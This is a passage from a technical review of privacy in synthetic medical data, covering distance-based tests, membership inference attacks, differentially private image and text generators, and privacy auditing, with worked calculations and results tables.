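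A dataset can pass a distance test even if it exposes everybody. A hospital could publish its real records with only the admission dates changed, each moved forward by ten years. If the distance gives enough weight to dates, every published record is far from every real one, and there are no exact matches. Yet anyone who guesses the change can recover the whole dataset. The test misses this because it measures how different two records look, not what someone can infer from one about the other.

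Yao and colleagues tested how often this happens with ordinary generators. They used IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN to produce more than 10,000 synthetic datasets from two census datasets and one bank dataset. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and source data, every synthetic dataset passed all three tests. The only failures came from BayNet, with 12% of its datasets failing on the British census and 0.4% on the bank data.

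They then attacked the 100 most isolated records in each combination, using shadow models. In most combinations, the AUROC reached 0.6 for a considerable share of these records, and for some it was above 0.8, even when the dataset had passed. The attacks did about equally well on datasets that passed and datasets that failed. The problem also extended beyond isolated people. When they attacked every training record for BayNet on the American census, the AUROC was at least 0.6 for 20% of the records.

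Diffusion models gave similar results. Attacks on synthetic bank data that had passed the DCR test identified more than 10% of the training records without wrongly flagging anyone. If a larger average DCR meant better privacy, it should have a strong negative correlation with attack success. For two diffusion models and two attacks, the correlations were 0.47, 0.11, 0.10 and −0.03. Each comes from only a few datasets, so the 0.47 doesn't prove that larger distances are worse for privacy, but none of the four is evidence that average DCR is a useful guide.

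None of these datasets was medical, but the argument does not depend on the type of data. A very low DCR is still a reason for alarm, because it shows that the generator mostly copies its training data, but a good score cannot show that a dataset is safe. Meeus and colleagues showed that distances between real records are also useful for choosing attack targets.

Publishing the test scores can itself leak private information, because they are computed from the real records, usually without noise, and the generator's ε does not cover them. Suppose a company lets users upload a synthetic dataset and reports the exact number of matches with the training data. A user could upload a single invented record, and a count of one would confirm that a real patient has exactly those values. If the service also reports the distance to the nearest real record, the user could change one value at a time,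 keep the changes that reduce the distance, and reconstruct a record without knowing any of its values beforehand. A single published score reveals far less than a service that allows many such queries.

### The evidence that larger datasets leak less

Most of the successful attacks above used small training sets. Stadler et al. and Meeus et al. trained their generators on only 1,000 records, and many hospitals have far more. One record among 20,000 has less influence on the generator than one among 1,000, and a generator with a limited number of parameters has less room to store each record. The attacker must also already hold the target's record, collect data on thousands of similar people and, for attacks that use shadow models, know which program the hospital used.

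The strongest evidence for this view comes from Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*. They took 21,057 intensive-care stays of 16,320 patients from MIMIC-IV. Each stay had nine measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and glucose, at 288 time points. They trained a GAN, a language model, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model, all without DP, and produced 20,000 synthetic stays from each. They also trained the generators on smaller subsets to see at what size leaks would begin.

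They then ran versions of the LOGAN, Monte Carlo, GAN-Leaks and DOMIAS attacks. With more than 500 training stays, no attack did better than guessing against any generator. With fewer, several worked, and the diffusion model was the most vulnerable. Its output was also much closer to the training stays than to held-out ones, which suggests it had overfitted. Attacks on fixed characteristics such as age, sex and race gave similar results for the two generators that could produce those characteristics.

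Some of the attacks used extra data on other patients. Zhumagambetov and colleagues took this data either from the same Boston hospital or from eICU, which covers other American hospitals. The attacks worked about equally well on the vulnerable generators with either source. A hospital is therefore little safer if attackers have no data on its other patients.

They conclude that synthetic data from generators trained on enough patients can count as anonymous. They also argue that DP would only make such data less useful, but they did not train a private generator to test this. Their finding agrees with DP, although they see a conflict between the two. DP gains privacy by training on small random groups of records. If the groups stay the same size, a larger dataset gives each patient a smaller chance of entering any one group, so ε falls too.

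*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (Espinosa-Dice, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) compared a new generator, RLSyn, with a GAN and a diffusion model, and also found less leakage from a larger dataset. On 180,746 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, an attack on RLSyn had an AUROC of 0.50, and the diffusion model had a similarly low risk. On AI-READI, a diabetes dataset with 4,537 days of data from at most 1,067 people, the AUROC was 0.544 for RLSyn and 0.601 for the diffusion model.

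The attack measured only the distance to the nearest synthetic record, without calibration. Since such a weak attack reached 0.601, a better one might have scored considerably higher. Each AI-READI row covers one day, and the average participant contributed about four rows. If some of a person's days were in the training data and others in the test data, the result understates how well an attacker could recognise that person.

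These studies leave little doubt that larger training sets reduce leakage on average. In van Breugel and colleagues' tests, the scores of all attacks fell to almost 0.5 as the training set grew. But there is no general safe size. Zhumagambetov and colleagues put the threshold at about 500 stays, but they used a single dataset for training and expect the margin of safety to shrink as attacks improve. Chen and colleagues could still attack generators trained on 8,192 patients, although they had access to the generator itself.

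### Why a failed attack shows less than a successful one

A successful attack proves that a dataset leaks, but a dataset that withstands one attack may still leak to another. Van Breugel and colleagues describe a 2020 competition in which no team's membership attack beat guessing on even half of the datasets. Better methods later succeeded against the same general kinds of generator, so the competition's result reflected the weakness of the attacks more than the privacy of the data. For this reason, van Breugel and colleagues warn against using DOMIAS to certify privacy.

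To check whether each attack works in an easy case, Zhumagambetov and colleagues gave it the real training data in place of the synthetic data. On time series, a version of LOGAN still failed once there were more than 250 training stays, as did DOMIAS with a neural network for estimating densities. Their failure against the synthetic data is therefore not evidence that the data are safe. A third attack, the calibrated version of GAN-Leaks, did no better than guessing on the real data at 16,000 stays. The case for the generators' safety depends on the remaining attacks, which passed the check.

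Even when an attack is sound, its average success can hide a few exposed patients, as it did for the classifiers of Knolle and colleagues. Suppose an attack gives 1% of the training patients a higher score than every outsider and does no better than guessing for the other 99%. Its AUROC is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

With 20,000 training patients and 20,000 outsiders, chance would typically move the AUROC by about 0.003, so nobody could reliably distinguish 0.505 from guessing, even though the attacker has identified 200 patients with certainty. Zhumagambetov and colleagues report the AUROC over all stays and did not use shadow models on the most isolated patients. Their results rule out widespread leakage to the attacks that passed the check, but they do not rule out the exposure of a few unusual people, which Stadler and colleagues found.

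With DP, a failed attack has a proof behind it. The limit on an attacker's true-positive rate also sets a limit on the AUROC. If δ is zero, and the guarantee covers replacing one record with another, the highest possible AUROC for a single target is

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

This upper limit is 0.52 at ε = 0.1, 0.73 at ε = 1, 0.98 at ε = 4 and 0.99995 at ε = 10. At ε = 1, no attack could reach the values above 0.8 that Yao and colleagues found for some people in datasets that had passed the distance tests.

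Attacks on private generators usually achieve less than these limits allow. Meeus and colleagues attacked PrivBayes on both censuses, choosing the most isolated people as targets. The attack worked quite well at ε = 100, and some people were still at risk at ε = 10, but it failed at ε = 1. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024) also tests PrivBayes, along with the count-based generator MST, and grew out of a competition that set ε to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

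Chen and colleagues used DP-SGD to train a GAN that generated faces. To keep the pictures good, they added so little noise that ε was above ten billion, but the attack still became weaker. Clipping and a little noise can therefore protect people against known attacks even when ε is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Chen and colleagues did not report this test on the medical records, because DP had made the output of their other generators unacceptably poor. Meeus and colleagues likewise mention doubts about how useful the output of PrivBayes is at low ε. Attacks also fail on a private generator that has learned almost nothing, so a failed attack is worth reporting only alongside a measure of utility on the same synthetic data.

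## Medical images and clinical notes: starting from pretrained models, from 2021

The private generators described so far learned almost everything from patients' records. This is hard even with tables of diagnosis codes, and scans and clinical notes need much larger networks. Developers of private image and text generators therefore usually start with a network already trained on public data and use the privacy budget to adapt it to a hospital's patients.

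### Why large networks need a head start

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, so the total noise grows with the size of the network. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) describes a model with more than 80 million parameters. If σ and C are both 1, the noise at each step has a length of about 8,900. The clipped gradients of 1,000 scans have a combined length of at most 1,000, which they reach only if they all point the same way. Most of the noise points in directions unrelated to the scans, but it still moves the parameters at random. To keep this from ruining the network, developers have to take smaller steps, and therefore more of them, which uses more of the privacy budget. Larger groups of records would help, but a hospital with 1,000 scans cannot form a group larger than that.

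A network trained on a large set of public photographs can already draw edges, textures and shapes. Fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on the hospital's data, takes fewer steps and so needs less noise for the same ε. Developers can also leave most of the parameters unchanged, commonly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large table of parameters and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models* (Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a table with 768 rows and 2,304 columns, which has about 1.8 million parameters, while the two thin tables together have 12,288. Across 12 such layers, this leaves 147,456 parameters to train instead of 21 million, and the length of the noise vector falls from about 4,600 to 384.

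Ponomareva and colleagues consider it largely impractical to train a complex image generator under strong DP using only limited private data. Learning from public data uses no privacy budget, so nearly all the best private image generators now start with public data.

### What private classifiers can do

A classifier trained on private synthetic images has the same ε as the images, because its training is post-processing. It therefore can't beat the best private classifier that could be trained directly on the real images at that ε. Results for private classifiers give a rough idea of how well a generator might do, although a generator has to learn the whole image and not only the signs of disease.

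In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (2024), Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues trained a network to recognise eight findings, such as fluid around the right lung, in chest X-rays from a German hospital. They had pretrained it on 210,652 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public American dataset. The table shows the AUROC on other patients' X-rays, averaged over the eight findings.

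| Patients | Training X-rays | No DP | ε = 7.9 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 153,502 | 89.7% | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| Women | 52,843 | 90.1% | 87.7% | 84.6% |
| Men | 100,659 | 89.5% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6% | 89.7% | 86.4% |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 91.0% | 89.0% | 86.0% |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 89.7% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 88.7% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2% | 85.5% | 82.2% |

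Patients under 30 had by far the fewest X-rays, yet the network did best on them at every ε. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that X-rays of young patients are easier to read, partly because these patients cooperate better during imaging. DP reduced performance slightly more for the oldest patients (6.0 points at ε = 0.5) than for the youngest (5.2 points).

At ε = 7.9, the loss ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 points across the eight findings. It tended to be larger for findings that were hard to recognise even without DP, and was almost unrelated to how common the finding was. Even the least common of the eight appeared in 2,602 of the test X-rays alone, so these results cannot show what happens to a disease with 50 patients. They therefore do not rule out the earlier calculation that a rarer diagnosis needs a larger ε.

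Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained a network to detect pancreatic cancer in CT scans, using 975 patients and no pretraining. AUROC was 99.7% without DP, 99.3% at ε = 8, 95.6% at ε = 1.1 and 86.8% at ε = 0.3. A small dataset can therefore be enough if the task is easy and ε is large. But at ε = 0.3, the CT network's AUROC fell by 13 points, twice as much as the X-ray network's.

The two guarantees are not comparable, because the one for CT covers a whole patient and the one for X-rays covers a single image. The X-ray dataset averages 4.3 images per patient. For a patient with four images, a per-image ε of 7.9 becomes about 32, and a per-image ε of 0.5 becomes about 2.

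### Public data with patients in it

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, which consists of real patients' X-rays. Their ε applies to the German hospital's patients but not to the Americans in MIMIC-CXR. This matters more for generators than for classifiers, since a diffusion model that memorised scans during pretraining may still reproduce them after private fine-tuning. Reproducing an image reveals nothing new if anyone can already download it, but some datasets that researchers call public are open only to people who have signed an agreement. A generator could reveal those datasets' contents to people who haven't.

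The problem is harder to check with language models, because their pretraining text is too long for anyone to read and may include personal details that people never agreed to share. Sarkar and colleagues suspect that some of the identifiers their models produced came from this text and not from the hospital notes.

One solution is to pretrain without real people's data, as in a method described by Ponomareva and colleagues that uses images from random processes. Another solution is to use DP for pretraining as well, as the developers of the language model VaultGemma did. Sarkar and colleagues report no detectable memorisation when VaultGemma was given the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a passage from its training data and tested on the next 50. However, its guarantee applies to individual passages of 1,024 tokens, so a person who appears in many passages has weaker protection.

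Pretraining on public data may help even if that data is very different from medical data. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* reports large gains from pretraining when the two kinds of data differ considerably. One of its tests used microscope images of tissue, which have little in common with photographs of dogs and cars.

### Private diffusion models

*Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (2022) was, as far as its authors knew, the first work to train diffusion models with DP. In each training step, a diffusion model receives an image with a random amount of added noise and predicts that noise, so the gradient depends heavily on which noise was added. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a remedy, noise multiplicity, which averages the gradients from several noisy versions of the same image before clipping. The average varies less, and the method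 uses no extra privacy budget because each image still contributes only one clipped gradient.

The 80-million-parameter model added pretraining to this approach. After private fine-tuning, it generated images in the style of Camelyon17, a set of small tissue images in which a classifier has to detect tumours. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, a classifier trained on private synthetic images of this kind was 91.1% accurate at ε = 10. This is one of the best results for any private medical generator, but the dataset suits the method unusually well because it contains about 300,000 images. These come from scans of whole slides, so a single patient can contribute thousands. A guarantee that covers only one image, as is usual in this field, gives such a patient no meaningful protection.

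Later systems run diffusion on a compressed version of each image, which saves computing time. In one system described by Ponomareva and colleagues, DP-SGD needs to train only about a tenth of the parameters. The compression network must be trained on public data, or its training must count toward the privacy budget, as it does for the autoencoder in RDP-CGAN.

Daum and colleagues used a compressed model of this kind to generate moving MRI scans of the heart in *On Differentially Private 3D Medical Image Synthesis with Controllable Latent Diffusion Models* (2024). They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. Mohammadi and colleagues give the model's FID as 15.4 without DP, 26.8 at ε = 10 and 29.8 at ε = 1. Adding DP at ε = 10 therefore raised FID by 11.4 points, but reducing ε tenfold to 1 raised it by only 3.0 more. This suggests that clipping or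 the training settings may be responsible for much of the loss in quality, as with Chin-Cheong and colleagues' generator of hospital admissions.

### What FID leaves out

To calculate FID, one puts the real and the synthetic images through a network called Inception, which learned to classify everyday photographs, and records the features it computes for each image. As Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, explain, FID then compares the mean and covariance of these features in the two sets:

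FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½).

Here μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance for the real images, and μ_s and Σ_s are those for the synthetic images. FID is 0 if the means and covariances match exactly.

These are averages over the whole set, so rare findings barely affect FID. Suppose a heart defect appears in one scan out of 500 and raises some feature by 10. If the generator never produces this defect, the mean of the feature falls by 0.02, which adds 0.0004 to the first term. FID also doesn't take labels into account. If a generator produced healthy hearts when asked for diseased ones, and diseased hearts when asked for healthy ones, FID could still be excellent, but a classifier trained on the images would be wrong about nearly every patient. The Inception network also may not capture every detail that matters to a cardiologist, such as the thickness of the heart's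 wall.

FID can be misleading about privacy, because a generator that reproduced its training scans exactly would have a perfect score. Some of the gap between 15.4 and 26.8 in Daum and colleagues' results could therefore reflect copying by the model without DP, but it is impossible to tell from FID alone.

FID also needs many images to be reliable. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, left it out of their comparison of image generators because their medical datasets had only 924 and 2,000 images. They judged the generators by how well classifiers trained on the synthetic images performed.

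### A private GAN for 210 brain scans

In *Privacy-Preserving Brain Tumor Data Augmentation via Differentially Private Conditional GANs*, Dhaif, Abbas and Ghindawi (2026) used an even smaller dataset and no public pretraining. They trained a GAN on 210 MRI images of 64 × 64 pixels, 70 for each of three types of brain tumour. They then generated 2,100 synthetic images, added them to the 210 real ones, and trained a classifier on the combined set.

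| | FID | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 38.5 | 87.1% |
| ε = 8 | 41.2 | 88.5% |
| ε = 4 | 48.9 | 89.2% |
| ε = 2 | 57.3 | 86.4% |
| ε = 1 | 72.1 | 79.8% |

FID got steadily worse as ε fell, but accuracy peaked at ε = 4. Dhaif and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of noise prevented overfitting. They may be right, but the test set had only 45 images, so the 2.1-point difference between no DP and ε = 4 is about one image. Another table in the article lists 91.4% accuracy for the GAN without DP, which would make it more accurate than the GAN at ε = 4.

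Dhaif and colleagues call this evaluation "train on synthetic, test on real", but they also trained the classifier on all the real training images. Training on those images alone gave 78.5% accuracy. At ε = 1, adding 2,100 synthetic images raised accuracy by 1.3 points, which is less than one more correctly classified test image would add. If a hospital released the classifier, the 210 patients would have no DP guarantee, because the classifier was trained on the real images without DP.

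The stated ε of 4 does not fit the printed settings either. With groups of 64, each image has a 30% chance of taking part in a step, and 500 epochs amount to about 1,640 steps. With σ = 1.5, the Rényi loss per step at α = 2 is

ln(1 + q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)) = ln(1 + 0.305² × 0.56) ≈ 0.051.

The total over all the steps is about 83, which converts to an ε of about 95 in ordinary DP with δ = 0.00001. Other values of α lower ε only to between 80 and 90. Either the settings in the article are wrong or the guarantee is about 20 times weaker than stated. Dhaif and colleagues did not attack the generator.

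Arroyo Galende and colleagues compared a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder on small medical images (retina scans and CT images of organs), training each with several amounts of noise. The GAN and the diffusion model kept more of their quality and usefulness than the variational autoencoder.

### Copies of scans and attacks on private generators

Dar and colleagues found that, without DP, medical diffusion models can copy far more of their training scans than GANs do. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) cites another comparison of the two, on brain MRI and chest X-rays, whose title begins "Beware of diffusion models".

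DP should prevent most of this copying, but few researchers have checked. Mohammadi and colleagues' list of medical studies that tested private models with attacks does not include the study by Daum and colleagues. Chung and colleagues ran attacks using 924 photographs of skin cancer and 2,000 chest X-rays. They compared diffusion models, GANs and other generators, some with DP at an ε between 10 and 500. In the attack on synthetic images, the attacker measures how closely a patient's image resembles the most similar synthetic ones. The attacker can practise on a sample of images already known to be in or out of the training set.

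With Stable Diffusion, a public image model, fine-tuned using LoRA and no DP, the attack found 7.9% of the training photographs of skin cancer and 15.3% of the training X-rays at a false alarm rate of 1%. The lowest figure for the skin photographs, 3.6%, came from DP-Sinkhorn, a private generator. But a classifier trained on DP-Sinkhorn's images was right only 56.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% for one trained on the LoRA model's images and 73.4% for one trained on real photographs without DP. Always guessing the most common of the three cancers would be right 41% of the time.

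The difference between 3.6% and 7.9% is uncertain because there are so few photographs. A false alarm rate of 1% means a handful of images, so one image more or less could change the result noticeably. Chung and colleagues also chose simple attacks so that they could use the same ones on every generator. The attack on synthetic images is not calibrated against a second generator, so a better attack might find more.

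They conclude that classifiers trained on synthetic images can balance privacy and accuracy better than classifiers trained with DP-SGD on real ones. This is consistent with the post-processing argument because the best synthetic images came from generators trained without DP, and the only evidence that those generators protect privacy is the results of these attacks.

The same is true of their results for skin tone. Compared with a classifier trained without DP, classifiers trained with DP-SGD lost an average of 6.9 points of accuracy for one of the lighter skin types and 9.0 for the darkest, which was rarer in the data. Classifiers trained on synthetic images lost 4.9 and 2.1 points respectively. But the averages for synthetic images combine generators with and without DP, so we cannot tell from them whether accuracy losses are more equal across the two groups with private synthetic images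 than with private classifiers.

### Private Evolution: choosing images without training

Fine-tuning with DP needs access to a model's parameters and a lot of computing power. Lin and colleagues avoided both in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) with a method called Private Evolution. It treats a public image generator as a sealed box that can do two things: produce a random image, or produce variations on an image it receives. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the steps:

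1. Ask the generator for a first set of random images.
2. Use another public network to turn these and the real images into lists of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists.
3. Have each real image vote for the synthetic image closest to it.
4. Add noise to the vote counts, and draw a new set of synthetic images in proportion to the noisy counts.
5. Ask the generator for variations on the chosen images, and return to step 2.

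A hospital can use a generator that belongs to a company it does not trust, because the generator never receives a real image. The hospital has to run the network in step 2 on its own computers, because that network processes the real images.

A real image can change only one count by 1 in each round. The noise therefore doesn't depend on how many parameters the generator has, which is the method's main advantage over DP-SGD, but it does depend on the number of rounds. With ten rounds, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the accounting used above for tables of counts gives noise with a standard deviation of about 16 votes. A synthetic image that gets votes from 200 patients will clearly stand out, but noise can hide the votes of 15 patients with a rare disease even if they all choose the same image.

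Ponomareva and colleagues recommend Private Evolution for datasets of fewer than about 5,000 images and for an ε below 1, where fine-tuning gives poor results. Lin and colleagues used it to generate detailed pictures of cats from only 100 private photographs, but medical images are a harder test because public generators already draw cats well. On Camelyon17, the synthetic images from Private Evolution gave a classifier accuracy of 79.6% at ε ≈ 7.6, compared with 91.1% for the fine-tuned diffusion model at ε = 10. Lin and colleagues started from a generator of everyday photographs, and 54.4% of the intermediate images they examined had the label "honeycomb", because a honeycomb's net-like pattern looks a little like cells.

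To check for copies, the researchers compared synthetic tissue images side by side with the most similar real ones and found that they differed. Like other distance-based tests, this comparison cannot show that no patient's data is exposed.

### Private language models for clinical notes

Private Evolution also works for text, using a language model to write notes and then reword them. But most work on clinical notes has used DP fine-tuning. Developers train a public language model on the real notes, treating each note as a record, clipping its gradient and adding noise. The guarantee covers everything the model writes, as long as nothing else in the process depends on the real notes.

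Sarkar and colleagues describe two earlier studies. In *Differentially Private Medical Texts Generation Using Generative Neural Networks* (2021), Al Aziz and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on i2b2 notes, a public collection, at ε = 23. At that level, one note could make an outcome almost ten billion times as likely, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. They did not test whether names or dates from the notes reappeared in the generated text. In *Controllable Synthetic Clinical Note Generation with Privacy Guarantees* (2024), Baumel and colleagues used a newer model, Phi-2, at ε = 2, 4 and 6. They ran membership attacks and found no clear relation between ε and the attack's success, even when they included a model without DP. Perhaps the attack was too weak to detect differences, or the model had learned too little from the notes for DP to matter.

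Sarkar and colleagues searched synthetic notes directly for identifiers. They fine-tuned three language models on 1,304 i2b2 notes, which already had realistic substitutes in place of the patients' real names and other identifying details. To generate a synthetic note, they took key phrases from a real note, removed any identifiers they found, and told the model to write a note using these phrases. They counted a real note as affected if one of its identifiers appeared in the synthetic notes written from its phrases. The table gives results for the shorter of two prompt lengths.

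| Model | Affected notes: ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | no DP | Key phrases used: ε = 1 | ε = 8 | no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 | 21.9% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 | 17.5% | 15.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 | 5.3% | 6.0% | 24.1% |

DP clearly reduced the number of affected notes for GPT-2, but it also stopped the model from following most of its instructions. The newer Llama 3.1 performed about the same on both measures with and without DP. In either case, it had probably learned little from the 1,304 notes and wrote mainly from the prompt and its general knowledge.

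The settings make it unsurprising that GPT-2 learned so little with DP. Each training step used only eight notes, whose clipped gradients add up to a length of at most 8, while the noise has a length on the order of hundreds, even with LoRA. Sarkar and colleagues measured utility only by how similar the synthetic notes were to the real ones, for example in wording. They did not test whether the synthetic notes were useful for tasks such as training a program to assign diagnosis codes.

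They conclude that DP fine-tuning alone does not prevent leaks, which they attribute to the guarantee covering whole notes rather than single words. But a guarantee for whole notes also covers every name in them. If a name occurs in only one note, then at ε = 1 the probability that the model produces it is at most 2.7 times the probability for a model trained without that note, plus δ. Here δ was 1/1,304, which adds up to one affected note across all the notes. If the training was as private as stated, at least about 10 of Llama 3.1's 27 affected notes would have been affected even if the model had not trained on the note in question.

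One of their examples shows how this can happen. A real note mentions that a man works at Alaska Air. The filter removed the company's name from the prompt but left "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote that the man worked at Alaska Airlines. A model that had never seen the notes might have guessed the same, so separating guesses from real leaks would require giving such a model the same prompts.

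The more serious leak is in the prompt. It also gave the man's age, heart disease, implanted defibrillator, medication and stressful family obligations, and most of this reappeared in the synthetic note. A colleague could recognise him from these details without the name of his employer. The model's ε does not limit this leak, because the prompt came from the real note without added noise. When Sarkar and colleagues left identifiers in the prompts, the number of affected notes for Llama 3.1 rose from about 30 to between 273 and 293, and ε had no consistent effect.

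A private generator of notes therefore needs private prompts. Developers could draw the key phrases from noisy counts or train a second private model to produce them, dividing the privacy budget between the phrases and the notes. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) describes Term2Note, which writes notes from medical terms under a formal DP guarantee. Its developers report that the notes resemble real ones and work well for predicting diagnosis codes, which is a more practical measure of utility than shared wording.

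Yue and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test of leakage by inserting five invented secrets into restaurant and shop reviews before fine-tuning GPT-2. Without DP, the model reproduced four of the secrets. With DP at ε = 4, it reproduced none, even when a secret appeared 100 times in the training data. The formula gives no useful guarantee for a secret repeated that often, so DP-SGD protected these secrets much better than its guarantee required.

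### A patient with ten notes

Hospitals often have many notes on the same patient, and these notes tend to repeat the patient's name, diagnoses and history. If the guarantee covers one note, group privacy multiplies ε by ten for a patient with ten notes, and δ by (e^(10ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). The table starts from δ = 0.00001 per note and shows the highest possible true-positive rate for a membership attack at a 1% false-positive rate.

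| ε per note | Highest TPR for one note | ε for ten notes | δ for ten notes | Highest TPR for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1 | 0.00016 | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.3% | 2.5 | 0.00039 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 5 | 0.0023 | no useful limit |
| 1 | 2.7% | 10 | 0.13 | no useful limit |

For this patient, an ε of 1 per note allows an ε of 10 and a 13% chance of exceeding it. With the δ of 1/1,304 that Sarkar and colleagues used, the patient's δ would be above 1, so the patient would have no guarantee. Some patients in their collection have several notes.

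It is usually better to make the patient, rather than the note, the unit of privacy. To give a patient with ten notes an ε of 1, the hospital could set ε to 0.1 per note, but this would add far more noise than most patients need. With Private Evolution, the hospital can protect whole patients by scaling down each patient's votes so that together they have a length of at most 1. If ten notes vote for ten different candidates, each vote counts as 0.32, and the patient's ε is the same as that of someone with a single note.

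## Checking whether the stated guarantee holds, from 2022

A stated ε comes from a proof about an algorithm, but patients' privacy depends on the program that implements it and on everything else people did with the data. If the program adds too little noise or leaves a step out of the privacy accounting, the error can't be seen by looking at the synthetic data.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested the published code of a new private training method that had beaten the best earlier results by a factor of 30. They showed with 99.9999999% confidence that the code did not satisfy its stated guarantee. They used a privacy audit, which attacks a system and measures how much it leaks. If the system leaks more than the stated ε allows, the proof or the code must contain a mistake. They write that both kinds of mistake are surprisingly common and can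 be very hard to find by reading.

### How an audit works

An audit uses the limit on membership inference in reverse. An attacker who achieves a certain true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) proves that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The auditors proceed as follows:

1. Choose a record that should be easy to detect, often called a canary. It may be an unusual real patient or an invented one.
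2. Train the generator many times on the same data, half the time with the canary and half the time without it.
3. Use some of these runs to build an attack that tells the two kinds of output apart, and others to choose the threshold at which it answers "yes".
4. Apply the attack to the remaining runs, and count the correct and the false alarms.
5. Work out the lowest TPR and the highest FPR that fit these counts at 95% confidence, and put them into the formula.

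Suppose a hospital claims ε = 1, and the attack has a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 1%. The ratio is 30, and ln(30) is about 3.4, which is above 1, so the claim looks false. But the 1% may be based on only a few false positives, so the ratio could be high by chance. The table shows what the auditors can prove using exact (Clopper-Pearson) confidence limits, which are standard in audits.

| Test runs with the canary, and as many without | Correct alarms | False alarms | TPR at least | FPR at most | Proven ε |
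|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 21.2% | 5.4% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 29.1% | 1.2% | 3.2 |

A hundred runs of each kind are just enough to refute a claim of ε = 1, but the auditors would need thousands to refute a claim of ε = 3 with the same attack.

The number of runs also limits how large an ε an audit can prove. With 1,000 test runs of each kind, an audit whose attacker never makes a mistake can show only that ε is at least about 5.6, because an error rate of up to 0.4% would still fit the counts. Proving that ε is above 10 would take about 81,000 runs of each kind, even with a perfect attacker.

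Auditors can do better if they know what kind of noise the program adds. For Gaussian noise, the two error rates of the best attack lie on a known curve, which depends on a single number:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the rates in the example give a μ of at least 1.48, which converts to an ε of about 7 at δ = 0.00001. The general formula proved only 2.7 from the same runs, but it makes no assumption about the noise.

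### Audits with a single training run

If a generator takes a day to train, 2,000 runs take more than five years of computing. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, avoid this by using many canaries at once. They toss a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, train the model once, and score each canary by how strongly the model appears to have learned it. They then guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and can skip the rest.

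At a given ε (with δ = 0), a guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. Because the coin tosses are independent, the auditors can compare the number of right guesses with this limit much as if they had run a separate experiment for each canary. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, ε is at least about 1.6.

According to *UniAud* (2025), audits of this kind lose power as the number of canaries grows, and auditors who see only the finished model get much lower values than those who can follow the training. Adding hundreds of invented patients as canaries may also distort the synthetic data. If it does, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest training two models with the same settings, one with canaries for the audit and one without them for release.

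Most one-run methods examine a trained model, but a hospital may release only a file of synthetic data. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) builds on these methods to audit the synthetic data directly, regardless of which program produced it.

### Why a low result proves little

An audit gives a lower bound on ε that depends on the attack the auditors tried. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro measured how much the choice of attack matters in *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024). They audited two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN, a GAN with noise in the discriminator's gradients. All three methods had finished in the top five of NIST's 2018 contest. The audits used census records and fire-department calls, with 10,000 trained generators per experiment.

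The table shows the ε they could prove for three of the programs when the stated value was 4. They used tiny datasets designed to make leaks as large as possible.

| Program | Attacker sees only the synthetic data | Attacker has more access |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.23 |
| MST (SmartNoise) | 0.00 | 3.10 |
| DPWGAN (NIST) | 0.00 | 3.02 |

For PrivBayes and MST, "more access" means that the attacker also has the trained generator. That was not enough for DPWGAN, where the attacker had to insert gradients during training. An auditor who tried only the attack on the synthetic data would have measured no leakage from MST or DPWGAN, even if their real ε had been somewhat above 4.

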